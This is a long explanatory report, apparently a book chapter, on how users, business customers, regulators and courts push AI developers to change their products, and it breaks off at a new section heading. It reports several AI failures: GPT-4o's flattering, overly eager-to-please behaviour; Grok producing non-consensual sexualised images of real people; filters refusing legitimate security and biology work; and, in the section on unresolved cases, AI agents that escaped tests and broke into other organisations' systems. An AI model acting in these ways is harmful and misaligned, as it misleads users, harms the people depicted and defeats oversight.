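On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. It had promised better communication only three months earlier, but Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no transition period. When a person's account received GPT-5, the older models disappeared from it.

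Complaints about the removal of GPT-4o filled OpenAI's question-and-answer session on Reddit. The next day, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote "ok, we hear you all on 4o" and said the model would return for Plus subscribers. VentureBeat reported that by 12 August it was back in the menu for all paying customers, and Altman was promising "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language #keep4o posts from only 381 accounts, made from 6 to 14 August. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model, and 13% described it as part of the user's work. A creative professional called the sudden loss a huge blow to business. Another user, who had named their companion Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

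The way OpenAI removed the model seems to have added to the anger. Of the 31 posts that used words such as "forced", about half also claimed a right to choose or be consulted, compared with 15% of the posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. That is too few posts to prove much, but the difference fits older research on software updates, in which people object more strongly to changes they can't refuse.

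OpenAI had reasons to want people to stop using GPT-4o. It described GPT-5 as less likely to encourage unhealthy emotional reliance, and one member of its technical staff later posted that he hoped GPT-4o would die soon. In April people had complained that GPT-4o was too eager to please, and in August others complained that its replacement was too cold. OpenAI saw some of the warmth that the August protesters missed as part of the defect. Nobody has shown whether the same people complained both times, but one default personality could not have satisfied everyone.

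OpenAI brought GPT-4o back only for paying customers, so free users who wanted it had to subscribe, for at least $20 a month. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) connected the reversal with customers leaving. In explaining the decision later, OpenAI mentioned only feedback from "a subset of Plus and Pro users", who are on two of its paid plans. In Hirschman's terms, these users had voice (they could complain) backed by the possibility of exit (they could cancel), and the public evidence doesn't show how much each influenced OpenAI. OpenAI may have excluded free users because it wanted to win back subscribers, or because running an extra model for hundreds of millions of people would be expensive.

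GPT-4o's return was also less complete than the menu suggested. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) recounts that OpenAI confirmed in September that ChatGPT might switch to a different model when a conversation turned sensitive or emotional, regardless of which model the user had selected. Many protesters had wanted GPT-4o for those conversations.

### One user in a thousand

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users only fifteen days' notice. The company said feedback from GPT-4o's users had directly shaped its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had better personalities and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. It added that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

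People protested again, partly over the newer model's colder personality (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), but OpenAI retired the older model on schedule. Wu collected 61,846 original posts under the hashtag between August 2025 and March 2026, from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. Posting peaked around the February retirement, at a higher level than in August. Software sorted the posts by the reasons they gave. The most common reason was trust in the model or a continuing relationship with it, which appeared in 37% of posts that gave any reason. Only about 2% of posts clear enough to classify were mainly about alternatives.

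The larger protest failed, although the smaller one had succeeded. This time OpenAI had given some notice and could point to improvements in the replacements, and families were by then suing it over conversations with GPT-4o. Any of these could explain why it didn't reverse its decision. Low usage probably mattered too, since keeping an old model running for few people takes money and engineers' time.

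But the 0.1% figure understates how many people wanted the model. OpenAI did not say whether it was a share of daily users, weekly users or some other total. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by late 2025, and 0.1% of 800 million is 800,000 people. Most users also could not choose GPT-4o, because only paying subscribers could use the model menu, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). If 5% of users were paying, for instance, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose. And many people keep the default, so some who liked GPT-4o may never have looked for it in the menu.

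A group this small hardly affects an average, so an A/B test might not detect its anger. Its members had to complain publicly to be noticed, and in public a few people can seem like many. The accounts Wu studied averaged nearly ten posts each, and even if every account belonged to a different GPT-4o user, they would make up less than 1% of those 800,000 people. OpenAI could not have learned from the hashtag alone what the rest wanted.

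According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, organisations on its Business, Enterprise and Edu plans could keep using GPT-4o until 3 April in custom GPTs, the versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for particular tasks. That gave them seven weeks longer than individual subscribers.

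## What can large paying customers get changed?

Organisations on OpenAI's business plans could use GPT-4o for seven weeks longer than individual subscribers, but the public record doesn't show whether any of them had asked for the extra time. A bank that dislikes a chatbot's behaviour complains privately to its account manager, often under a confidentiality agreement. Neither side publishes the complaint, so outsiders can't count these complaints or work out how many succeed. They have to infer business customers' influence from contracts, product terms and the few disputes that became public. Much of this evidence concerns Anthropic, which had to disclose a lot about its customers in 2026 before selling shares to the public.

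### What a business account includes

OpenAI and Anthropic both treat business customers, including developers who build the models into their own software, differently from people with a personal account.

| | Personal account | Business or developer account |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The company can change the default model at any time | Developers can usually choose a dated version that stays the same |
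| Notice before retirement | Fifteen days for GPT-4o in 2026 | At least 60 days under Anthropic's policy for developers |
| Support | Help pages and feedback buttons | An account team, for larger customers |
| Settings | Personal preferences, such as tone | Standing instructions for everyone who uses the customer's product |
| Training on conversations | Yes, unless the user opts out | No, unless the customer agrees |

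A company that has tested its software with a dated version of a model can keep using that version while the developer changes the default for everyone else, so it has less need to complain. It can also write its own instructions for the model, and under OpenAI's Model Spec these outrank a user's requests. A passenger who dislikes an airline's chatbot may therefore have to complain to the airline.

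Paying customers may have someone to contact about a problem without having a right to a fix. Anthropic tells commercial customers who want restricted models or extra privacy controls to contact their account team. But under its terms for schools, Anthropic can use their feedback without any obligation to them.

Because developers don't train on business conversations by default, businesses contribute less to the ratings and examples that shape a model's behaviour. A law firm could hold thousands of conversations about contracts without affecting the reward signal. But the firm can describe a defect to a person, attach examples and mention that its contract is up for renewal, while a consumer's thumbs-down is one rating among millions and doesn't explain what was wrong. However, the developer may not learn of a defect that mainly affects business use until a customer reports it.

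### Five customers and 40 million

Customers who pay by usage supplied 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions supplied the other 21%, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile that draws on the share prospectus. This split doesn't exactly separate businesses from individuals, since companies also buy subscriptions. But Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, attributes about 80% of revenue in the first half of the year to enterprise customers who pay by usage.

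More than 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 each in the year to September 2026. Together they brought in $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue, and about 40 million smaller customers brought in the rest. The average spending in each group was roughly

large: $26.1 billion ÷ 11,900 = $2.2 million

small: $9.2 billion ÷ 40 million = $230

Losing one average large customer would therefore cost Anthropic as much as losing more than 9,000 small ones. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about 250 large customers spent more than $10 million each. The five largest supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, nearly the same share as the 40 million small customers did over the full year.

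Anthropic used to depend even more on its largest customers. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026), a Chinese article that cites Reuters, reports that two unnamed customers each provided 12% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. Some investors have guessed that they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two coding tools. If so, each could complain on behalf of many programmers, and each already offers its users rival models.

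Many of Anthropic's contracts let customers reduce or stop their usage with little or no notice. According to Sacra, Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Anthropic has been offering lower prices to customers who commit to minimum spending over several years, and those who accept give up some of the leverage they get from being able to leave.

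Business customers probably have less influence at OpenAI, whose ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users.

### Three faults in Claude

In early August 2025, some users began to report that Claude's answers had got worse. According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), these reports were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. They became more frequent and persistent in late August, and the company opened an investigation, which found three faults in the systems that run the model. One sent some requests to the wrong servers, another put stray characters into answers, and the third interfered with how the model chose its next word.

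The longest-lasting fault affected some requests to the Sonnet 4 model from 5 August to 4 September, according to Anthropic's incident page, as recorded in *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025). Another affected Sonnet 4 and a smaller model from 26 August to 5 September. Anthropic was still finding affected models on 12 September and closed the incident on 17 September, according to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). The company took weeks to notice the longest-lasting fault but fixed it within days of starting to investigate in earnest.

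Anthropic's usual tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its scores barely moved. Privacy rules also stopped engineers from reading conversations that users had not reported, which made the faults harder to reproduce. The routing fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4, rising to 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

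The complaints very probably led to the repair. Anthropic says they prompted its investigation, and its account is more believable because it includes the embarrassing admission that its own tests had failed. It did not say how many complaints came from businesses. Large and small customers shared the affected systems, so subscribers paying $20 a month also benefited from the repair.

### Twelve weeks of compulsory storage

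Some businesses use AI models under zero data retention, an arrangement where the developer does not store their prompts or the model's answers. In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering it for its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. From 9 June it would keep prompts and answers for 30 days on every platform, according to its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports that the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements.

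Anthropic wanted the data because some misuse shows up only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will work. A filter that checks each prompt separately may miss the pattern.

Companies objected, and some may have bought less. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) mentions the storage rule, unpopular models and a strong rival from OpenAI among Anthropic's troubles in the third quarter, when its growth slowed. On 20 August Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to let companies keep the data themselves. Anthropic confirmed this in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) on 1 September, twelve weeks after the rule took effect.

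Under the new system, a customer stores its conversations in its own cloud account and encrypts them with its own keys. Anthropic's software, or the cloud provider's, scans them for suspicious patterns and sends any warning to the customer's security team. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, no employee of either company can read the conversations, and the customer pays for the storage. The system entered public testing in late November.

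This is probably the best-documented change that business customers have won from an AI developer. Anthropic says it worked with more than 100 of them, and Wells Fargo's security chief said "We helped shape these safeguards", as quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. The new system also addresses their exact complaint. But competition may have mattered as much as the complaints, because The Stack reported that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August.

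The customers did not get everything they wanted. When the plan leaked, Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* that a compulsory copy would still exist, which was what some companies objected to.

While the new system was being prepared, however, Anthropic gave eligible customers ordinary zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. For them, it went back to checking requests one at a time, although it had said in June that this could miss serious attacks. An attack run through one of those accounts could harm non-users, and nothing suggests that anyone represented them in the discussions with customers. People on Anthropic's consumer plans, whose conversations it was already storing before June, did not get a zero-retention option.

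### Refusals and vetted professionals

A model that refuses dangerous requests protects people outside the conversation, but it will also refuse some legitimate requests. This most affects people whose ordinary work resembles misuse, such as an engineer testing the security of her own company's network or a biologist studying a toxin. When Anthropic released Fable 5, the model's filters could block questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and pass them to a less capable model. According to Forrester, Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

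As with an average error rate, the rate for a small group such as these specialists could be much higher than that figure. The figure also includes requests that the filter was right to block, so it does not measure wrongful refusals.

Anthropic gives some professionals a separate version with different safeguards. Mythos 5 uses the same underlying model as Fable 5, but Anthropic at first offered it only to selected cybersecurity partners, the US government and approved biology researchers. Anthropic also limited the next version, Mythos 5.1, to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

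A good argument for vetting is that a developer can check a hospital's identity and purpose more easily than an anonymous subscriber's. But vetting favours organisations that already have a relationship with the developer, and an independent researcher with the same legitimate need may be left with the default. OpenAI's programme for cybersecurity work, which opened in February 2026, reduces this problem by letting individuals apply and verify their identity.

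Customers' complaints may have changed the ordinary version too. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it announced improved safeguards and said it was responding to feedback "on price, data retention, and safeguards", quoted in CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. That suggests customers had some influence over the filters, though it doesn't show which customers or how many wrongful refusals the change prevented.

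### The Pentagon's demand

The US Defense Department signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic in July 2025, but the two later fell out over what the department could do with Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States, while the department wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). They disagreed over whether the contract should rule out some uses even if they were legal.

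Anthropic refused to give way. In February 2026 President Donald Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused it of endangering national security, and the government designated it a supply chain risk. The designation also restricted defence contractors' use of Claude in their work for the Pentagon, so its effect went beyond the loss of one contract. An ordinary customer that stops buying a product can't require other companies to stop using it.

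The department had relied on two separate legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The appeals ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. Anthropic said it was considering whether to seek further review.

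The judge's reasoning points to a weakness that other large customers share. They can choose a model version and write instructions for it, but the developer decides how to train the next model.

The contract was worth about 4% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion, so the company could afford to lose it. The wider restrictions were a greater financial risk, because Anthropic could not know in February how many contractors would stop using Claude. It took that risk partly over harm to people under government surveillance, who might never use its products. Anthropic states in its prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), that as a public benefit corporation it must weigh its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people "materially affected by our conduct". But Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where only stockholders can sue to enforce that duty.

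### Do enterprise customers come first?

Large customers get better terms, but they don't always get what they want. Anthropic refused the Pentagon outright, and in June it imposed the storage rule on customers whose agreements had excluded storage. It also made only limited concessions on price. In June Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described companies' growing resistance to AI bills and reported that a consultant's client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. In September Anthropic cut by 75% the charge for reusing text that Claude had already processed, but left Fable's basic prices unchanged.

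Anthropic also has a financial reason to be lenient with customers who break its rules. It estimated that they supplied 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Every account it closes for misuse costs it money, and the people harmed by that misuse are usually not its customers. The estimate doesn't prove that Anthropic tolerated these customers, since it may have identified some only after they had paid.

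The claim that enterprise customers come first is therefore mostly right about storage, notice and access, but much weaker about how a model behaves for everyone. No public case clearly shows a large customer getting a chatbot's general default changed, whereas ordinary users helped get the flattering version of GPT-4o withdrawn in days. Business customers may have won such changes in private, but they often don't need them. When the chocolate and furniture makers complained, Kodak had to improve a film that families could also buy. But an AI developer can give a large customer its own storage, a fixed version or a separate set of safeguards without changing the default for everyone else.

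## When do regulators and courts force a change?

A bank that dislikes an AI product's default behaviour can negotiate separate terms. A woman whose photograph a stranger has altered with a chatbot may not have an account with the company, so she needs a regulator or a court to put pressure on it. In four well-known disputes, the developer changed its product after someone took legal action but before any final ruling. The intervals below run from the first formal step to the main change.

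| | ChatGPT in Italy | Character.AI | ChatGPT and teenagers | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged harm | Misuse of personal data, no age checks | A teenager's death | A teenager's death | Sexualised images of real people |
| First complainant | The privacy regulator | A mother in Florida | Parents in California | Members of the public |
| First formal step | Order, 30 March 2023 | Lawsuit, 22 October 2024 | Lawsuit, 26 August 2025 | French investigation, 2 January 2026 |
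| Main change | Privacy tools and an age question, 28 April 2023 | No open-ended chat for under-18s, 25 November 2025 | Parental controls, 29 September 2025 | Limits on editing photographs, 14 January 2026 |
| Interval | 29 days | 13 months | 34 days | 12 days |

### Grok's pictures

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, is built into his social network, X. xAI launched an image-editing feature on 29 December 2025, according to PPC Land (2026). People used it to undress women in ordinary photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly on X.

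The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, or roughly 11,000 an hour, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts this more firmly, as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. Australia's online safety regulator, however, said in January that the cases it had reviewed for child exploitation did not so far meet the legal threshold.

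Australia's regulator had been receiving reports of sexualised Grok images since late 2025, according to *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026). Lawfare recounts that Musk was dismissive at first and posted pictures of himself in a bikini. French prosecutors confirmed on 2 January that they would investigate, after complaints from members of parliament. India sent X a formal notice the next day, and on 5 January Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, gave X until 9 January to explain itself.

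On 9 January X limited image generation to paying subscribers. Nolan (2026) reports in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* that victims and lawmakers called the limit "insulting" and "not effective". According to TechSpot, it stopped free users only when they asked for an edit in a public reply to Grok, and they could still edit images on X's desktop site or in the separate Grok app. The British prime minister's office said X had turned unlawful images into "a premium service", but also that the change proved X could act quickly when it wanted to, according to The Week's *Why X could face UK ban over Grok deepfake nudes*.

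Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia restricted it on the 11th. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on the 12th, and California's attorney general announced his own on the 14th. That day X said the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people into "revealing clothing such as bikinis", even for subscribers. It also said it would block all users from generating such images "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", as DW quotes the statement.

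Andrews notes that X made the changes shortly after California opened its investigation, but a few hours is too short for the investigation to have prompted them. The content of the changes is better evidence of X's motives. X blocked some images only where they were illegal, which points to legal risk as a motive. It also acted first on Grok's public posts, the part of the problem that outsiders could see and count, which suggests publicity mattered too. X also faced some commercial risk, because three US senators had asked Apple and Google on 9 January to enforce their app-store rules against X and Grok. No court had ruled and no regulator had fined X over the images. The threat of legal action, reinforced by two countries having already cut off access, was probably decisive, but only because the scandal was so public.

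### Did Grok stop?

Nine Reuters reporters tested the repair almost immediately. They gave Grok fully clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked it to put the subjects in sexualised or humiliating poses, often adding that the person had not consented. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January (82%) and 29 of 43 in late January (67%). With so few requests, the drop could be due to chance, and X did not say whether it had changed anything in between. Grok's public account had largely stopped producing these images, so the January changes had worked there.

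ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests, so refusing was technically possible and xAI had chosen a different default. Virginia's attorney general later alleged that Grok's published instructions included a direction to "assume good intent".

A reporter from The Verge found that Grok still readily undressed men, including himself, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*. Most complaints were about women and children. If X tuned its filters to those complaints, it would have missed the same defect in pictures of men.

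Offlimits, a Dutch centre that helps victims of online sexual abuse, brought the most consequential test. Jahangir (2026) explains in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* that the centre received a surge of reports after the editing feature launched and decided that regulators were moving too slowly. It sent X and xAI a formal demand on 4 February and then sued. On 9 March the companies wrote to Offlimits that Grok could no longer make such images. The same day, Offlimits uploaded one photograph of a real person and got a sexualised video back.

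On 26 March, 50 days after the formal demand, the Amsterdam court ordered the companies to stop. It found that they had not shown that their safeguards worked (Golunova, 2026, *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*). Offlimits therefore didn't have to explain how the filters failed; one counterexample was enough to cast doubt on the companies' assurances. The court also rejected xAI's argument that responsibility lay with the users who typed the requests, since xAI controlled what Grok could do.

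The court set a penalty of €100,000 a day for each company that disobeyed, up to a limit of €10 million each, which a company would reach after 100 days. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, estimated the legal risks related to Grok at more than €460 million when it prepared to sell shares. Clubic also reports that in June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still accessible on Grok's website. Some of them may have predated the order, but the company had not removed them.

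### Two families and two chatbots

Anyone on X could see the Grok images, but the conversations that led to lawsuits over teenagers' deaths were private, and the parents learned of them only afterwards.

Character.AI let people talk to invented characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with one of them. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google on 22 October. The same day, Character.AI announced pop-up messages directing people to a suicide prevention line, a reminder after an hour of use and changes to what its characters would say to under-18s. It added a separate model for teenagers in December, days after two more families sued. The following March, it added activity reports for parents.

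These measures did not satisfy outside testers. In September 2025 two American campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, reported on 50 hours of conversation using accounts registered to children. They counted 669 harmful interactions, about one every four and a half minutes. The groups were campaigning against the company and decided for themselves what counted as harmful, but even the count under a much stricter definition of harm would have been bad for a product that had already had three rounds of safety changes.

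Pressure from officials then increased. A federal judge had refused in May to dismiss Garcia's case, and in September the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, demanded information from Character.AI and six other companies. On 28 October, senators from both parties introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. The next day, Character.AI said it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November, citing recent news reports and questions from regulators. Its chief executive said that under-18s were fewer than a tenth of its users, so the company could afford the ban. The lawsuit alone had produced warnings and filters, and pressure from regulators and legislators probably led the company to add an age limit.

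OpenAI moved faster. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August, alleging that its software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that no one had intervened. OpenAI denies that it caused his death.

On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and said it would introduce parental controls. It released them on 29 September. A parent can link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off some features and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating users' ages from their behaviour to apply stricter defaults to those who seemed to be under 18.

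A company is unlikely to design and build all of this in 34 days, so OpenAI had probably started some of the work earlier. But the lawsuit and the publicity around it very likely determined when the controls came out. Raine's father and Garcia also testified to the US Senate on 16 September, and California passed a law on companion chatbots that autumn.

Geoffrey Fowler, a *Washington Post* columnist, got round the controls within minutes by logging out and opening a new account. In October 2025 OpenAI said that, in its own tests, its latest model behaved as intended in 91% of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI had defined the intended behaviour with help from clinicians. These tests measure the model's answers, so they cannot show whether teenagers are safer.

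Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so those cases will not produce a ruling on whether a chatbot caused a death. The families had leverage because American law lets close relatives sue for wrongful death. Most people with a smaller grievance against a chatbot could not find a lawyer to take the case.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

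In Italy, by contrast, the data protection authority acted without any victim having to sue. On 30 March 2023, ten days after a bug exposed some ChatGPT users' chat titles and payment details, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It objected that OpenAI had shown no legal basis for training on that data, that ChatGPT made false statements about people, and that nothing kept children from using it. OpenAI responded by blocking access to ChatGPT from Italy.

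In April the authority published a list of conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI met enough of them for ChatGPT to return on 28 April. The company published a fuller privacy notice and asked Italian users to confirm that they were over 18, or over 13 with a parent's consent. It also gave everyone in Europe, including people who had never used ChatGPT, a form for objecting to the use of their personal data in training. Few other remedies for chatbot defects have given affected non-users their own way to send feedback.

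The law clearly forced these changes, because they followed a published list and the service came back once OpenAI had made them. But OpenAI said it could not technically correct false statements about people, so the authority accepted deletion instead. The age question also relied on children telling the truth.

The authority later concluded that OpenAI had broken the law. In December 2024 it announced a €15 million fine, partly over the lack of age checks and the legal basis for training. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. By then, the product changes OpenAI had made under the authority's order had been in place for almost three years.

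### Who may complain under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act now provides three ways to complain about AI in particular.

| | Who can use it | What it covers | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 85 | Any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach | Any breach of the Act | A national market surveillance authority, which checks products on sale |
| Article 89 | Downstream providers, companies that build products on someone else's model | Breaches by developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT | The Commission's AI Office |
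| Article 90 | A scientific panel of independent experts | General-purpose models that may pose a serious risk across the EU | The AI Office |

Article 85 is the only one of these that a job applicant or a woman in a faked picture can use directly. Complainants don't have to be customers or victims. The authority must take their complaints into account when it decides what to investigate, but the Act does not entitle them to a decision. European data protection law is stronger here because it lets people go to court if a regulator ignores their complaint.

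If her complaint is about a general-purpose model itself, she has no equivalent right before the AI Office, though a start-up that pays for access to the model does. She could write to the scientific panel, but its experts choose whether to issue an alert.

All three articles took effect as scheduled on 2 August 2026, but amendments that the EU adopted earlier that year delayed most duties for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, until December 2027 or later, partly because the harmonised standards were not ready. A rejected applicant can therefore complain today, but those duties may not yet apply to the software's maker.

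No public decision appears to have resulted from any of the three routes so far. Some people may have used the routes, since authorities need not publish the complaints they receive. In some countries, it may be unclear where to complain. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament raised concerns that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the Act's newest ban, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

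That ban is largely a response to Grok, and it took eleven months for complaints about that product to become a rule for every company selling in the EU. Since 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), the Act has prohibited AI systems that make sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without consent, or child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

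The rule may not cover everything people complained about, though. It refers to a person's "intimate parts" or "sexually explicit activities" (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Many of Grok's pictures showed women in bikinis, and a company could argue that these show neither.

### Cases without an ending

Most of the official cases over Grok were still open in early December 2026. The European Commission opened its investigation of X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. Vergnolle points out that X has published three annual risk reports, none of which assessed Grok. One report rated the spread of child abuse material on X as a "low risk item".

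Ofcom's case is also undecided after almost eleven months. Ofcom planned to test Grok with its own accounts in February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert, but its October update, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), includes no results from those tests. Ofcom found that some unverified accounts could get past X's age checks for pornography. X fixed the problem at once, and Ofcom narrowed its investigation to illegal content. The investigation has produced only this one repair, and the fault was unrelated to the reports about Grok that started it.

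The Labour MP Jess Asato asked Britain's High Court in July to order permanent safeguards against sexualised images of her (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November. Virginia's attorney general argues that limiting image generation to subscribers didn't stop the abuse and "simply made that generation profitable" (AsiaOne, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images*). The company replied that such images have "no place on X or in Grok", that it adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics, and that it has sued users itself.

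OpenAI and Anthropic face a different kind of case, over AI agents that escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' computer systems. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month. Since August the Commission has been able to test general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers these tests, so the new powers may not apply. Both companies had disclosed such incidents themselves, so regulators didn't need a complaint from the public.

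### Delay, borders and small websites

Even a fast regulator takes months to reach a decision. Ofcom contacted X within a week of the editing feature's launch, but as Ofcom (2026) explained in February, it must gather evidence, issue a provisional decision and hear the company's reply before it can rule. A fair procedure protects companies from arbitrary punishment, which matters to them, as the annulled Italian fine shows. But Grok produced an estimated 3 million images in eleven days, and a decision a year later can't undo that.

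Companies can respond before a decision, as X did in January, but tests are needed to show whether the response worked. A regulator that took X's announcement at face value would have considered the matter closed. In the Grok case, the useful tests came from journalists and a victims' charity.

The law also protected some people more than others. Ofcom could investigate images shared on X, but British law gave it no power to investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok app. *Regulators Are Going After Grok and X* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Malaysia lifted its restriction in January after X added safeguards, while Indonesia set further conditions and Brazil gave xAI 30 days. Indian officials were still dissatisfied after X blocked 3,500 items and deleted more than 600 accounts, because they wanted changes to the underlying policy. Political pressure can also weaken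 a regulator's position. After Ofcom opened its case, the US State Department warned Britain that "nothing is off the table", according to Lawfare.

A fix may also apply only in some countries. X applied part of its January restrictions only where the images were illegal, and Ofcom (2026) confirms that British law does not require platforms to restrict what people in other countries see. A woman in a country without such a law could therefore still appear in an image that X would have blocked in Britain. Even the Dutch order protects only people living in the Netherlands, although Offlimits' lawyer reads it as requiring the companies to withdraw the undressing function everywhere.

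A legal challenge in one place can change a product everywhere when the company finds it simpler to change it for everybody. OpenAI offered its parental controls worldwide after a lawsuit in California. Nieuws.nl's *Rechter handhaaft verbod AI-naaktbeelden in Minnesota* (2026) reports that xAI sued to overturn Minnesota's ban on AI-generated nude images, the first by an American state, and that a federal judge left the ban in force while the case continues. A company has less reason to fight a state law that affects only that state's residents, so xAI may have expected the ban to affect its product elsewhere. It may also have feared that other states would copy the ban.

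*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes and similar material. The search linked 50 members to such material, 46 of them women, although only eight had manipulated pictures online at the time. Most of the harm was on small sites, which are often based abroad and harder to find than large companies, while the EU's strictest duties apply to the biggest platforms. Victims usually had to find and report the pictures themselves, and most of the women in Grok's pictures lack the staff who can help members of parliament do this.

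## Who writes the technical standards for AI?

The EU postponed most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems partly because the supporting technical standards weren't ready. A technical standard is a document of requirements that the members of a standards body agree on and publish. The Act says that software for ranking job applicants, for example, must be accurate enough and trained on representative enough data, but it doesn't give a figure for either. JTC 21, a committee that two private European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up in June 2021, is responsible for much of that detail. Campaigners say technology companies dominate the committee, while the European Commission says more than half of the committee's experts come from outside industry. Outsiders can't check who is right because nobody publishes a list of the members and their employers.

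### From a request to a presumption

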